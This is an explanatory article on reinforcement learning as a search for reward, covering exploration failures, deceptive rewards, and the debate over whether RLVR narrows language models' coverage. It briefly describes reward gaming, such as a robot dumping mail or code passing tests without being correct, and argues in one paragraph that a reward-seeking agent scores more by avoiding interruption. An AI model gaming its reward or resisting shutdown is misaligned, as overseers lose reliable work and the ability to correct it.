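# Reinforcement learning as reward-driven search: single-mindedness and the safeguards against it

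## How reinforcement learning searches for reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It tries a behaviour, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon, Atari video games and Go, and since 2022 developers have applied it at scale to the large language models behind chatbots. Critics call this kind of learning single-minded because, they argue, the search ignores anything the number leaves out. How true that is, and how much it matters, depends on how the search works.

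### Agent, reward and return

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state), chooses an action, and then receives the next state and a reward, which is a single number. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. A natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. The agent picks actions using its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters, θ.

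Most actions matter for what they lead to, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole episode such as one game. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines the objective as an expected discounted return. Written out term by term, with r_t for the reward at step t and the first step numbered 0, it is

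$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\,\big]$$

The objective is the sum of the rewards over an episode of T steps, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t, averaged over all the episodes that the policy and the environment could produce together. The designer chooses γ, which determines how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29, so the agent does better to wait for it than to take an immediate reward of 5. With γ = 0.5, the same reward counts as only 1.25, and the agent should take the 5.

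### One step of the search

Training uses sampling to search for a policy that maximises J. Outside toy problems, there are too many policies to list, and designers rarely know the environment's probabilities well enough to calculate the best one. The agent acts, a grader (the program, learned model or person that produces the score) rates the outcome, and an update rule makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. The agent's next attempts come from the updated policy, so what it tries depends on which earlier actions happened to score well.

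Policy-gradient methods carry out this shift directly on the network's parameters. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, uses the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here G is the return that followed action a, α is the step size, and b is a baseline, a typical return to compare against. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely. The update moves them in that direction if the return is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

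Suppose an agent faces a single choice between action A, which always gives a reward of 1, and action B, which always gives a reward of 3. Its policy has one preference parameter, h, for each action, and the probability of choosing A is e^(h_A) / (e^(h_A) + e^(h_B)). Both preferences start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. Let α be 0.4 and, for now, let b be 0. The agent draws A and receives a reward of 1. The gradient of ln π(A) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to A's preference and −0.5 with respect to B's. A's preference therefore rises to 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, B's falls to −0.2, and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

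That step went in the wrong direction, since B's reward is three times as large. Had the agent drawn B, B's preference would have risen by 0.4 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.6 and its probability to 0.77. The two draws were equally likely, so B's preference rises by 0.2 on average. That is the right direction, but the theory guarantees it only for the average update. A single training run depends on which actions are drawn, and A is now more likely to be drawn than B. A second draw of A would raise its probability to 0.67.

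Subtracting a baseline b from each payoff helps a good deal. With b = 2, the average of the two payoffs, drawing A gives 1 − 2 = −1 and lowers A's preference, while drawing B gives 3 − 2 = 1 and raises B's. Either draw now moves the policy towards B, and the average change is the same as before. But the agent has to estimate the baseline from returns it has already received. If it has only ever drawn A, its estimate is 1, so the update is zero and it has learned nothing about B. In larger problems the guarantee is weaker still, because small uphill steps lead to a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves although a very different behaviour would score higher. This is why the field has long been preoccupied with exploration, which means trying actions whose value is still unknown and giving up reward available now to do so.

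### Language models and their graders

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which fits the scheme above closely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out the correspondence in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model itself, and an episode is one complete response. The environment only appends the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the grader gives the whole response a single score. Developers nearly always set γ to 1, because a lower value would favour short answers by shrinking the final reward with each extra token.

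The two common training methods differ mainly in the grader, which in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a second neural network. As Lambert describes the pipeline, developers start from a model that can already follow instructions, collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, and fit a reward model to those judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The fit assumes that the probability of a person preferring one response depends on the difference between the two scores. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the usual form, a logistic curve on which equal scores imply an even split and a 2-point lead implies that people choose the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. People grade a sample of comparisons, and the reward model extrapolates from that sample to every response the language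 model tries afterwards. Its score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the intended goal.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gives a fixed reward if the check confirms the answer and nothing otherwise. It presents the method as a simplification of earlier work that trained models on answer matching or on the results of running code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where such checks exist, including mathematics (symbolic algebra or a proof checker), programming (unit tests, which run the code on sample cases) and games. Its version of the RLVR objective also penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's choices have moved from those of a reference policy. RLHF commonly includes a similar penalty.

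RLVR began as a small part of training. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made the method famous in early 2025, used about 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to train the underlying model. Lambert reports that the share has grown considerably since, which makes any weakness in the search more likely to show.

### What a reward leaves out

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns by imitation. Pretraining raises the probability of the next token in existing text, and supervised fine-tuning does the same for example answers that people supply. These updates are close to the policy gradient, because both move the parameters along the gradient of ln π for a response. Imitation uses responses that somebody else wrote and always gives them full positive weight, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses and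 weights each one according to its score.

A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains hundreds of tokens of information about how to proceed. A pass-or-fail reward on the same problem contains at most one bit, which covers the whole attempt, including any lucky guesses and faulty steps. The reward measures how good the attempt was by the grader's standard, but contains no information about what the designer intended when choosing that standard or which of the many ways to reach a high score the designer would have accepted.

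Reinforcement learning gets its strength from rewards that leave open how to earn them, whereas imitation keeps a system close to what its demonstrators did. Yang and colleagues attribute "Move 37", a celebrated and unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, to a reward that did not prescribe how to play. The same freedom also allows ways of scoring highly that nobody would want, and the update rule reinforces them in the same way.

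### Three claims and two kinds of failure

The charge that reinforcement learning is single-minded combines three claims. The first is that the search settles early, with the learner repeating a behavior that earns reward and missing a better one. The second is that the learner games the reward, earning it in a way that defeats its purpose. *Social Impact*, a section of an artificial-intelligence textbook, describes a delivery robot that throws all the mail in the garbage so that no mail remains undelivered. The third is that a policy that avoids interruption can earn more reward than one that permits it, because an agent rewarded for continuing its task loses reward when someone stops it or changes the task.

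Each claim can hold without the others. The two-action learner that gets stuck on A has an accurate reward and does not game it, and its operator can restart it at will. The mail-dumping robot has searched very well, as measured by its reward, and its owner may still be able to switch it off. A robot rewarded for correctly delivered letters, even one that has found the best possible route, collects less reward if someone switches it off at noon. This reward is arguably wrong too, since the designer also wanted the switch to work, but the problem would remain even if the reward described the delivery task perfectly, so it needs separate treatment. The argument is about which policies score well. Whether trained systems actually come to pursue reward in this way is a separate, empirical question.

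Settling early and gaming the reward correspond to two kinds of failure that people often confuse. In a search failure, a policy with a higher return exists and training misses it. In a specification failure, the policy with the highest return is not the one the designer wanted. To tell them apart, take the behaviour the designer wanted and score it with the reward used in training. If it beats what the agent learned, the search missed something. If it scores lower, the reward is at fault. (Both can be wrong at once, when the wanted behaviour beats the learned one but some unwanted behaviour would beat them both.)

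Both search failures and specification failures occur in RLVR. A popular RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when every answer in the group is wrong, each score equals the average, so the update is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is a search failure, whereas a program that passes the unit tests without being correct is a specification failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this second kind of failure the only way RLVR can fail. That is defensible as a claim about the grader, but it overlooks questions for which the model never samples a correct answer.

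Even a carefully considered reward can be misspecified. Van Roy describes an environment with three states: a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount. The agent rarely leaves the waiting state, must cross the stepping stone to reach the goal, and then returns to waiting. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full circuit then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. Suppose also that the designer sees the stepping stone as a sign of progress and scores it at +1 instead of −1. On this proxy, the circuit earns about 0.21 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1. The best policy on the proxy is therefore to stay there permanently, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. Van Roy's general theorem covers any reward that includes,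 to some fixed degree, credit for states that merely lead to reward. The same failure occurs however small that degree is, once the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

Better search makes this outcome more likely, because a clumsy learner might never discover that standing still earns reward. A remedy for one kind of failure can therefore worsen the other, and watching the agent does not always reveal which kind has occurred. In an early RLHF experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, researchers fitted a reward to people's choices between short clips of play. The trained agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled at the top. Van Roy attributes the stall to the learned reward, which reflected people's approval of progress towards the key and so rewarded the agent for being on the ladder. If that is correct, more exploration would not have moved the agent,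 even though it seemed to have settled early.

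## Why the search can settle for a worse solution

Exploration trades off against exploitation, which means choosing whatever has produced the most reward so far. A search usually fails because it explores too little or in the wrong places.

Some rewards make exploration much harder than others. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call a reward sparse when an agent must take a precise sequence of many actions, sometimes hundreds, between one reward and the next. A deceptive reward is worse, because it gives the agent regular feedback that leads away from the best policy. Their example is a robot rewarded for finding survivors at a disaster site. Survivors are rare, so the reward is sparse. If the designers also penalise damage to the robot, early exploration brings mostly penalties, and the robot learns not to explore.

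### A near reward and a far one

An agent can move left or right. Moving left first earns 3 and ends the episode. Moving right ten times in a row earns 10, but moving left partway through ends the episode with nothing. An untrained policy picks each direction half the time, so it earns the reward of 10 once in 2^10 = 1,024 episodes on average. Over 500 episodes, the chance that it never earns the reward of 10 is (1023/1024)^500, or about 61%, while it earns the reward of 3 about 250 times.

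Whether the agent should go right depends on the discount factor. The far reward arrives on the tenth move, after nine steps of discounting. With γ = 0.9 it is worth 10 × 0.9^9 = 3.87 at the start, so an agent that goes left for the reward of 3 has missed a better policy. With γ = 0.8 it is worth only 1.34, so going left is the best policy under the designer's objective. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but only the first is a search failure. A designer who still wants the agent to reach the 10 with γ = 0.8 should raise the discount factor, since more exploration would not help.

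At γ = 0.9 the agent's trouble goes beyond bad luck. Suppose the policy moves right with the same probability p at every step. Its expected return is

$$J(p)=3(1-p)+3.87\,p^{10}$$

At p = 0.5 the return is 1.50. Raising p lowers the return until p reaches about 0.75, where the return is 0.97, and then the return climbs towards 3.87. Below that value of p, the average update points the wrong way, whereas in the two-action example of the previous section it pointed the right way and only unlucky draws misled the learner. Always going left is therefore a local optimum, and the reward is deceptive.

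*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes two standard tests that closely resemble this problem. In DeepSea, an agent descends a ten-by-ten grid and finds the treasure only if it moves right at all ten steps. Random play has the same 1-in-1,024 odds, but there is no nearby reward to distract the agent. In RiverSwim, which does have a nearby reward, a swimmer in a chain of six states earns 5 for each stroke left at the near end and 10,000 for a stroke right at the far end. It can reach the far end only by swimming many steps against the current.

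Sometimes the right decision is to stay with a smaller, known reward. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models a forager on a line of sites, with a known reward of 1 at one end and a larger, undiscovered reward at the other. The forager moves at random with a fixed probability and otherwise heads for the best reward it has found. When time spent searching is counted against the forager, the best probability for a far reward of 2.5 at a distance of 10 steps is zero, even though a forager that knew about the far site would prefer it. Doubling the far reward to 5, or halving the distance, makes some exploration worthwhile. The expected reward usually has two peaks, one at zero exploration and one at an intermediate rate, so a little exploration can lower the expected reward even when more would raise it.

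Unlike the forager, developers mostly care about the policy at the end of training. Reward lost along the way matters to them only because of the computing time spent, so giving up the search early is harder to justify in training than it is for a forager.

### How early success starves exploration

In the ten-move problem, suppose training has cut the probability of a right first move to 10%, with later moves still random. The agent now reaches the far reward about once in 5,120 episodes. If that probability falls to 1%, the agent reaches it about once in 51,200. Each reward of 3 makes the agent less likely to find the far reward, which is the only discovery that could correct it.

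*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this process can continue forever, even with only two actions. One action gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0. The agent learned with the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action drawn, and the baseline was set to −1. Both rewards were above that baseline, so whichever action the agent drew became more likely. The paper calls this committal behaviour. In batches of 100 runs at three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the action with no reward. A baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this problem. But the paper also gives a three-action case, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, in which the baseline that minimises the noise in the updates can still lead to a worse action.

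The plain policy gradient is safer because it commits to an action more slowly. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, for a single repeated choice, it never keeps drawing one action forever and converges to the best action with probability 1, at any constant step size. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that an algorithm can converge to the best policy with probability 1 only if any commitment to worse actions is slow. Under the plain gradient, if the agent keeps drawing the same action, the probability left for all the others shrinks roughly as 1/t after t draws. The sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, so another action eventually comes up. If the probability shrank as 1/t² instead, the sum would be finite and the agent might never draw another action.

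The agent can still take a long time to draw another action. If its probability of doing so at step t is exactly 1/t, an agent that has drawn only the worse action for 1,000 steps still has about a 10% chance of drawing nothing else before step 10,000. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) reports that the standard method needs a "frustratingly large amount of experience" to escape from such a state. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. In the ten-move problem, a chance move to the right earns nothing unless nine more follow it.

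### Experiments with deceptive rewards

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, built video games to test for this weakness. In DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between two paths to the exit. One has gold coins near the start, and the other has more coins farther away. The player cannot switch after choosing. They trained five agents with A2C, a widely used policy-gradient method, for five million frames each. On the two smaller levels the agents learned the better path, though the second took several times longer than the first. On the third and largest level the agents converged on the path with the nearer coins.

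For comparison, the researchers ran six planning programs, which had an exact simulator of the game but only 40 milliseconds to choose each move. The average scores were:

| Program | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (trained) | 5.0 | 3.79 | 2.0 |
| YBCriber | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Return42 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| greedySearch | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.23 |
| aStar | 3.36 | 3.54 | 1.33 |
| NovelTS | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
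| sampleMCTS | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.99 |

Only YBCriber got the top score on every level, so the trap is not unique to reinforcement learning. Any method that can examine only a small share of the possible futures has to choose which to examine first, and nearby coins are easy to find.

Training made the agents worse at two of the other games. In Flower, a seed is worth nothing at first but grows into a flower worth 10 points if the player leaves it alone. As the A2C agents got faster at their circuit of the flower beds, they picked the flowers younger and their scores fell. In Invest, the player gives points to a banker and gets more back later. Untrained agents ran into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. With training, they first learned to avoid the bankers, because handing over points was an immediate loss, and later went back only to the banker who repaid them soonest.

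These are small games and an old algorithm, but deceptive rewards still cause trouble in current work. *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on a slippery eight-by-eight grid with a goal worth 0.25 near the start and a goal worth 1 in the far corner. The agent's actions were all random at first, and the random share was gradually reduced to 1%. When this reduction took the first half of training, 18.8% of 32 runs ended with a policy that reached the near goal more often than the far one, but none did when it took the whole of training. The reward was the same on both schedules, so the trapped runs were search failures.

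Lee and colleagues mainly propose multiplying rewards by a factor that grows during training, which gives recent experience more weight. This speeds up learning, which helps only when the early rewards lead toward the better solution. On an ordinary version of the grid, growth of 50% per 100,000 steps raised the success rate from 48% to 58%. On the deceptive grid, 94% of runs with the same setting got trapped, and 59% did even with the slower reduction in random actions. For the larger benchmarks they used 2%, which improved average scores.

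A penalty can do the same damage as a tempting reward. In the MysteryPath task, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) adds a small penalty for each step off the correct path. A perfect agent never leaves the path, so the best policy is the same with or without the penalty. Yet with the penalty, success fell to zero for every network design compared. The agents stopped falling off the path and stayed on squares they had already found to be safe until each episode ended at its 128-step limit. The same kind of penalty did no such harm in a second task, where agents had nowhere to wait without being penalized.

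Researchers do not always distinguish settling for a worse solution from gaming the reward. *SAGE* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite search queries, describes agents that copied the original query unchanged, and calls this both reward hacking and a deceptive local optimum. The second label implies that a better rewrite would have scored higher with the same grader, in which case the problem was in the search. The remedy fits that reading because it combines a penalty for exact copies with prompts that encourage the model to try alternatives.

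### Paying the agent to explore

The most common remedy is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

For two actions, the entropy H is 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0 when the policy always picks the same one. The designer adds a multiple of H to the reward, so the agent loses some reward by becoming certain. In the ten-move problem, with a bonus of weight 1 on the first choice, the best policy still moves right on that choice about 5% of the time. If later moves stay random, the agent reaches the far reward about once in 11,000 episodes. It can still discover that reward but is unlikely to, because independent random choices rarely produce ten moves in the same direction.

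*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) tested this with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy. A long corridor had a reward of at most 0.1 near its start and a reward of 1.0 at its far end, and the algorithm got stuck at the smaller reward. The MysteryPath agents showed the same problem more clearly, since their choices remained highly random while they made no progress. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds random noise to the rewards, which makes the policies more varied during training. The paper reports that this helps soft actor-critic and another standard algorithm escape local optima when used in addition to the usual entropy bonus.

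A curiosity bonus rewards unfamiliarity. One common form adds β/√N to the reward, where N counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state. The bonus is β on the first try and a tenth of that on the hundredth. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bonuses for the ten untried moves to the right are worth up to 6.5 at the start, which is more than the 3 on the left. This total isn't available to the agent in advance, but it gets a bonus for each step into a new state, which gives it a reason to keep going. In MysteryPath, two such bonuses returned the success rate of two of the network designs to between 55% and 60%, the level they had reached without the penalty. One bonus was 2.6 times the size of the penalty and the other only 0.3 times, so the exact amount seems to matter little there.

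But the bonus changes the reward, which can cause a specification failure. *Goal Hijacking*, a post on a personal blog, considers a goal that gives its reward once and ends the episode, in a world so large that an agent can keep collecting novelty bonuses indefinitely. If the bonus is b per step, reaching the goal means giving up future bonuses worth γb/(1 − γ). For b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, these are worth 9.9, so an agent one step away from a goal worth 8 does better by turning around. A bonus for surprise can fail even in a small room, because a television showing static never becomes predictable. In a small world, bonuses that shrink with each visit don't distract the agent forever, but they still pull it away from its task until they become small.

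Whitney and colleagues tested the effect of a novelty bonus on four simulated control tasks. On the original versions, which agents can solve with random actions, the bonus significantly impaired learning in two tasks and made no difference in the other two. On harder versions with sparse rewards, it helped in two and hurt in two. Their alternative trains two policies on the same experience, one for the task reward alone and one for novelty alone. During training the agent favours actions that both policies rate highly, and at test time it uses only the task policy. This method found the far reward in the corridor and never did worse than soft actor-critic on any of the eight tasks. It was slower in a case they built with a tiny goal near the start, which small random movements found first. They concluded that no exploration strategy is best everywhere.

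### Go-Explore

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* requires hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Ecoffet and colleagues report that algorithms without curiosity bonuses scored 2,500 or less, even after as many as 22 billion frames of play. The best algorithms with bonuses averaged about 11,500. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons why the curiosity bonuses did not raise scores further.

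One problem is known as detachment. An agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the western one, then wander by chance into the eastern one and explore it until nothing there is new. The unexplored half of the western maze is still worth visiting, but the way to it leads through familiar ground that no longer earns a novelty bonus, and the agent may have forgotten the route.

The other is derailment, where the agent fails to get back to a promising place it has already found. An ordinary agent tries to return by rerunning its policy with random actions mixed in, and on a long route one wrong action can ruin the attempt. If each of 100 steps has a 5% chance of going wrong, and any error ruins the attempt, the agent arrives about 0.6% of the time.

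Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to remember promising places and to return to them before exploring further. It works as follows:

1. Shrink each frame of the game to an 11-by-8 greyscale image, and treat all frames that produce the same small image as one "cell".
2. Choose a cell from an archive, which at first contains only the starting position. Favour cells with few visits and cells that recently led to new ones.
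3. Return to that cell without any random actions. The easiest way is to restore a saved state of the simulator.
4. Explore from there with random actions.
5. Add every new cell to the archive, along with the route to it, and replace a stored route when a better one turns up. Then go back to step 2.
6. Once the archive contains a high-scoring route, train a neural network to imitate it under random disturbances, so that the final policy works without saved states.

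Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, almost four times the previous best. When it grouped game states by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held, the average rose to 666,474 and the best run passed 18 million. The game and its scoring had not changed, so the earlier plateaus were search failures. However, Go-Explore had the advantage of training in a deterministic simulator that it could return to a saved state at will, which a robot in a real building cannot do.

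### Whether objectives mislead search

A more radical response is to stop rewarding progress towards the objective. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that pursuing the objective may itself cause a search to get stuck. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the trap, so escaping it starts with pushing them together. A score for how far apart the fingers are would penalise that first move. They add that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write a score that rewards the intermediate steps, which they call stepping stones.

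Lehman and Stanley tested the idea by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. Evolutionary search selects and mutates whole networks, so the experiment applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy. In the objective-driven version, a network scored better the closer its robot finished to the exit. In novelty search, a network scored better the farther its robot finished from where other robots had finished, and the exit played no part in selection. A control version selected networks at random.

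In the easier maze, novelty search and the objective-driven version both succeeded in all 40 runs, but the objective-driven version needed about three times as many trials. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, and robots had to move well away from the exit before they could reach it. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, the objective-driven version in 3, and random selection in 4. Schilling, Ritter and Ohl (2019) explain in *From Crystallized Adaptivity to Fluid Adaptivity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a distance score gives the same value to every point on a circle around the exit, whether the point lies on the way out or in a dead end. They see the same weakness in deep reinforcement learning, which they say narrows towards a single solution.

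Novelty search's success depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could leave the maze for open space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the objective-driven version in 2, which was not a significant difference. Robots could now finish in endless new places that had nothing to do with the maze. Describing behaviour in more detail did no comparable harm. Novelty search still solved the enclosed maze when the researchers recorded each robot's position 200 times per trial, giving 400 numbers to compare. Novelty search seems to work less well when robots can easily produce many new but useless behaviours. The researchers had also helped the search by basing novelty on where the robot finished, which is what matters for getting out.

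A further objection to novelty search is that it can require many experiments. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) develops a novelty search for chemistry and materials science, but describes most established versions as sample-inefficient and ordinary optimisation as highly effective when the user knows what to maximise. Because each experiment is expensive, its method uses a statistical model to predict which ones will give new results. The aim is to map the range of possible outcomes, which is a different task from finding one particular solution.

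AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, both built by Google DeepMind, are the best counterexamples to the general claim. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone, with the result of each game as its only reward. Both pursued a single fixed objective and found strong moves that experts had overlooked. Commentators at first took AlphaGo's Move 37 for a mistake, and AlphaZero's chess games included long-term sacrifices that surprised grandmasters. A program rewarded only for novelty could keep earning rewards by losing at Go in new ways, so it might never learn to win.

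Several features of these systems made the distant reward reachable. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so even a beginner wins some games and learns from them. The program also looks ahead before each move, using a rule that favours moves it has examined less often. This works like a curiosity bonus, but it affects only which moves the program considers, not the reward for winning. The rules of the game also provide a perfect simulator. Self-play does not guarantee success, though. Lehman and Stanley point out that in evolutionary experiments, similar contests between learners have often stalled at a mediocre level or cycled through the same strategies.

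The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about objectives in general. In the maze, the search was misled by distance to the exit, which the designers used as a stand-in for getting out. A reward only for getting out would not have misled the search, but it would have been sparse, and random attempts might never have earned it. Whether such a reward works depends largely on how likely the starting policy is to succeed by chance, and that likelihood is very different for a pretrained language model than for an agent that begins with random moves.

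## Whether reinforcement learning narrows what language models can find

A pretrained language model can already solve many problems some of the time, so reinforcement learning usually has successes to strengthen from the start. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model solutions it could not produce before or mostly makes it repeat solutions already within its reach. Those who hold the second view also think the model loses some of its rarer solutions, which would be a form of settling early.

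### Measuring what a model can reach

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k averaged over many problems estimates the model's coverage, the share of problems it can solve within k attempts.

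Researchers do not know p, so they draw n samples and count the c correct ones. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives the standard estimator:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@k estimate is the share of all possible groups of k samples, drawn from the n samples taken, that contain a correct answer. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. When k equals n, the estimate is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise. If both are 256, a problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts on average gets an estimate of 0 about 37% of the time, so small changes in coverage can be noise.

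Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the solve rates as follows:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does better with up to six attempts and worse with seven or more. It is better for a user who wants one answer, while the original is better for someone who can check hundreds of attempts automatically. Losing the second problem is a failure of the search rather than the reward, because a policy that always solved both problems would also have the highest pass@1.

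### The evidence for narrowing

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to the AIME, an American competition. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the untrained ones overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

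A large k also gives a model more chances to guess the right answer. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the school problems that each model solved least often. The untrained model had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. Programs that pass unit tests are much harder to guess, and the coding results showed the same pattern.

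They also claim that the trained model's solutions were already among the untrained model's likely outputs. The evidence for this is weaker, because they compared probabilities on only two problems. Changing the algorithm made little difference to the results, while distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k tested.

Zhou explains how a rare solution can disappear even if no update penalises it directly. RLVR often samples eight answers per problem. At a solve rate of 2%, all eight are wrong 85% of the time, and under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the model learns nothing from that problem. Updates on easier problems change the same parameters and narrow the model's choices, so the rare solution may become too unlikely to sample before training has strengthened it. If training used exact averages instead of samples, the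 usual objective would make every correct solution more likely, so the rare solution disappears because too few answers are sampled.

### Longer training and more attempts

The main opposing evidence comes from ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. Its researchers argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and had tested mostly in areas the starting models already knew well. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, ProRL lastingly expanded the model's abilities on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but progress levelled off on others.

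Four of ProRL's authors later helped test its models for losses as well as gains. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared the models with the starting model question by question, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, only 9 of them in mathematics. It failed on 175 that the starting model had solved, and both models solved another 2,388.

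The results varied widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and ProRL both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL's first version stayed ahead of the starting model at the largest number of attempts tried, which fits the case that reinforcement learning expands what models can find.

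ProRL's progress stalled after about 3,000 training steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) restarted it by raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. For a problem the model solves 2% of the time, this cuts the chance that every attempt fails from 72% to about 1 in 31,000. Accuracy improved again, which suggests the stall came partly from too little sampling, though higher accuracy does not by itself mean wider coverage.

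Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that each side is right about a different stage of training. Early on, training strengthens common successful choices and barely changes rare ones. Once the common choices are nearly certain, their probabilities can hardly rise further, and a rare but better choice can become more likely when the model happens to sample it. Experimental results don't follow this order as neatly. When Wu and colleagues followed a different model over 300 steps, new solutions on two hard benchmarks appeared partway through, but losses outweighed them by the end. Between ProRL's two versions, gains rose from 36 to 48 and losses from 163 to 175.

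### The dispute in 2026

Reinforcement learning can make some new problems solvable even as the overall share a model can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems. The model came to solve some test problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it now failed all 256 attempts on a larger number that it had previously solved. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

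They then trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and, unlike in GRPO, did not subtract the group average, so training made the sampled mistakes less likely. Training on these problems raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level on difficult benchmarks, whereas training only on problems the model already solved tended to lower it. This is the best evidence that reward alone can widen coverage, and it suggests that much of the usual loss comes from continuing to train on solved problems.

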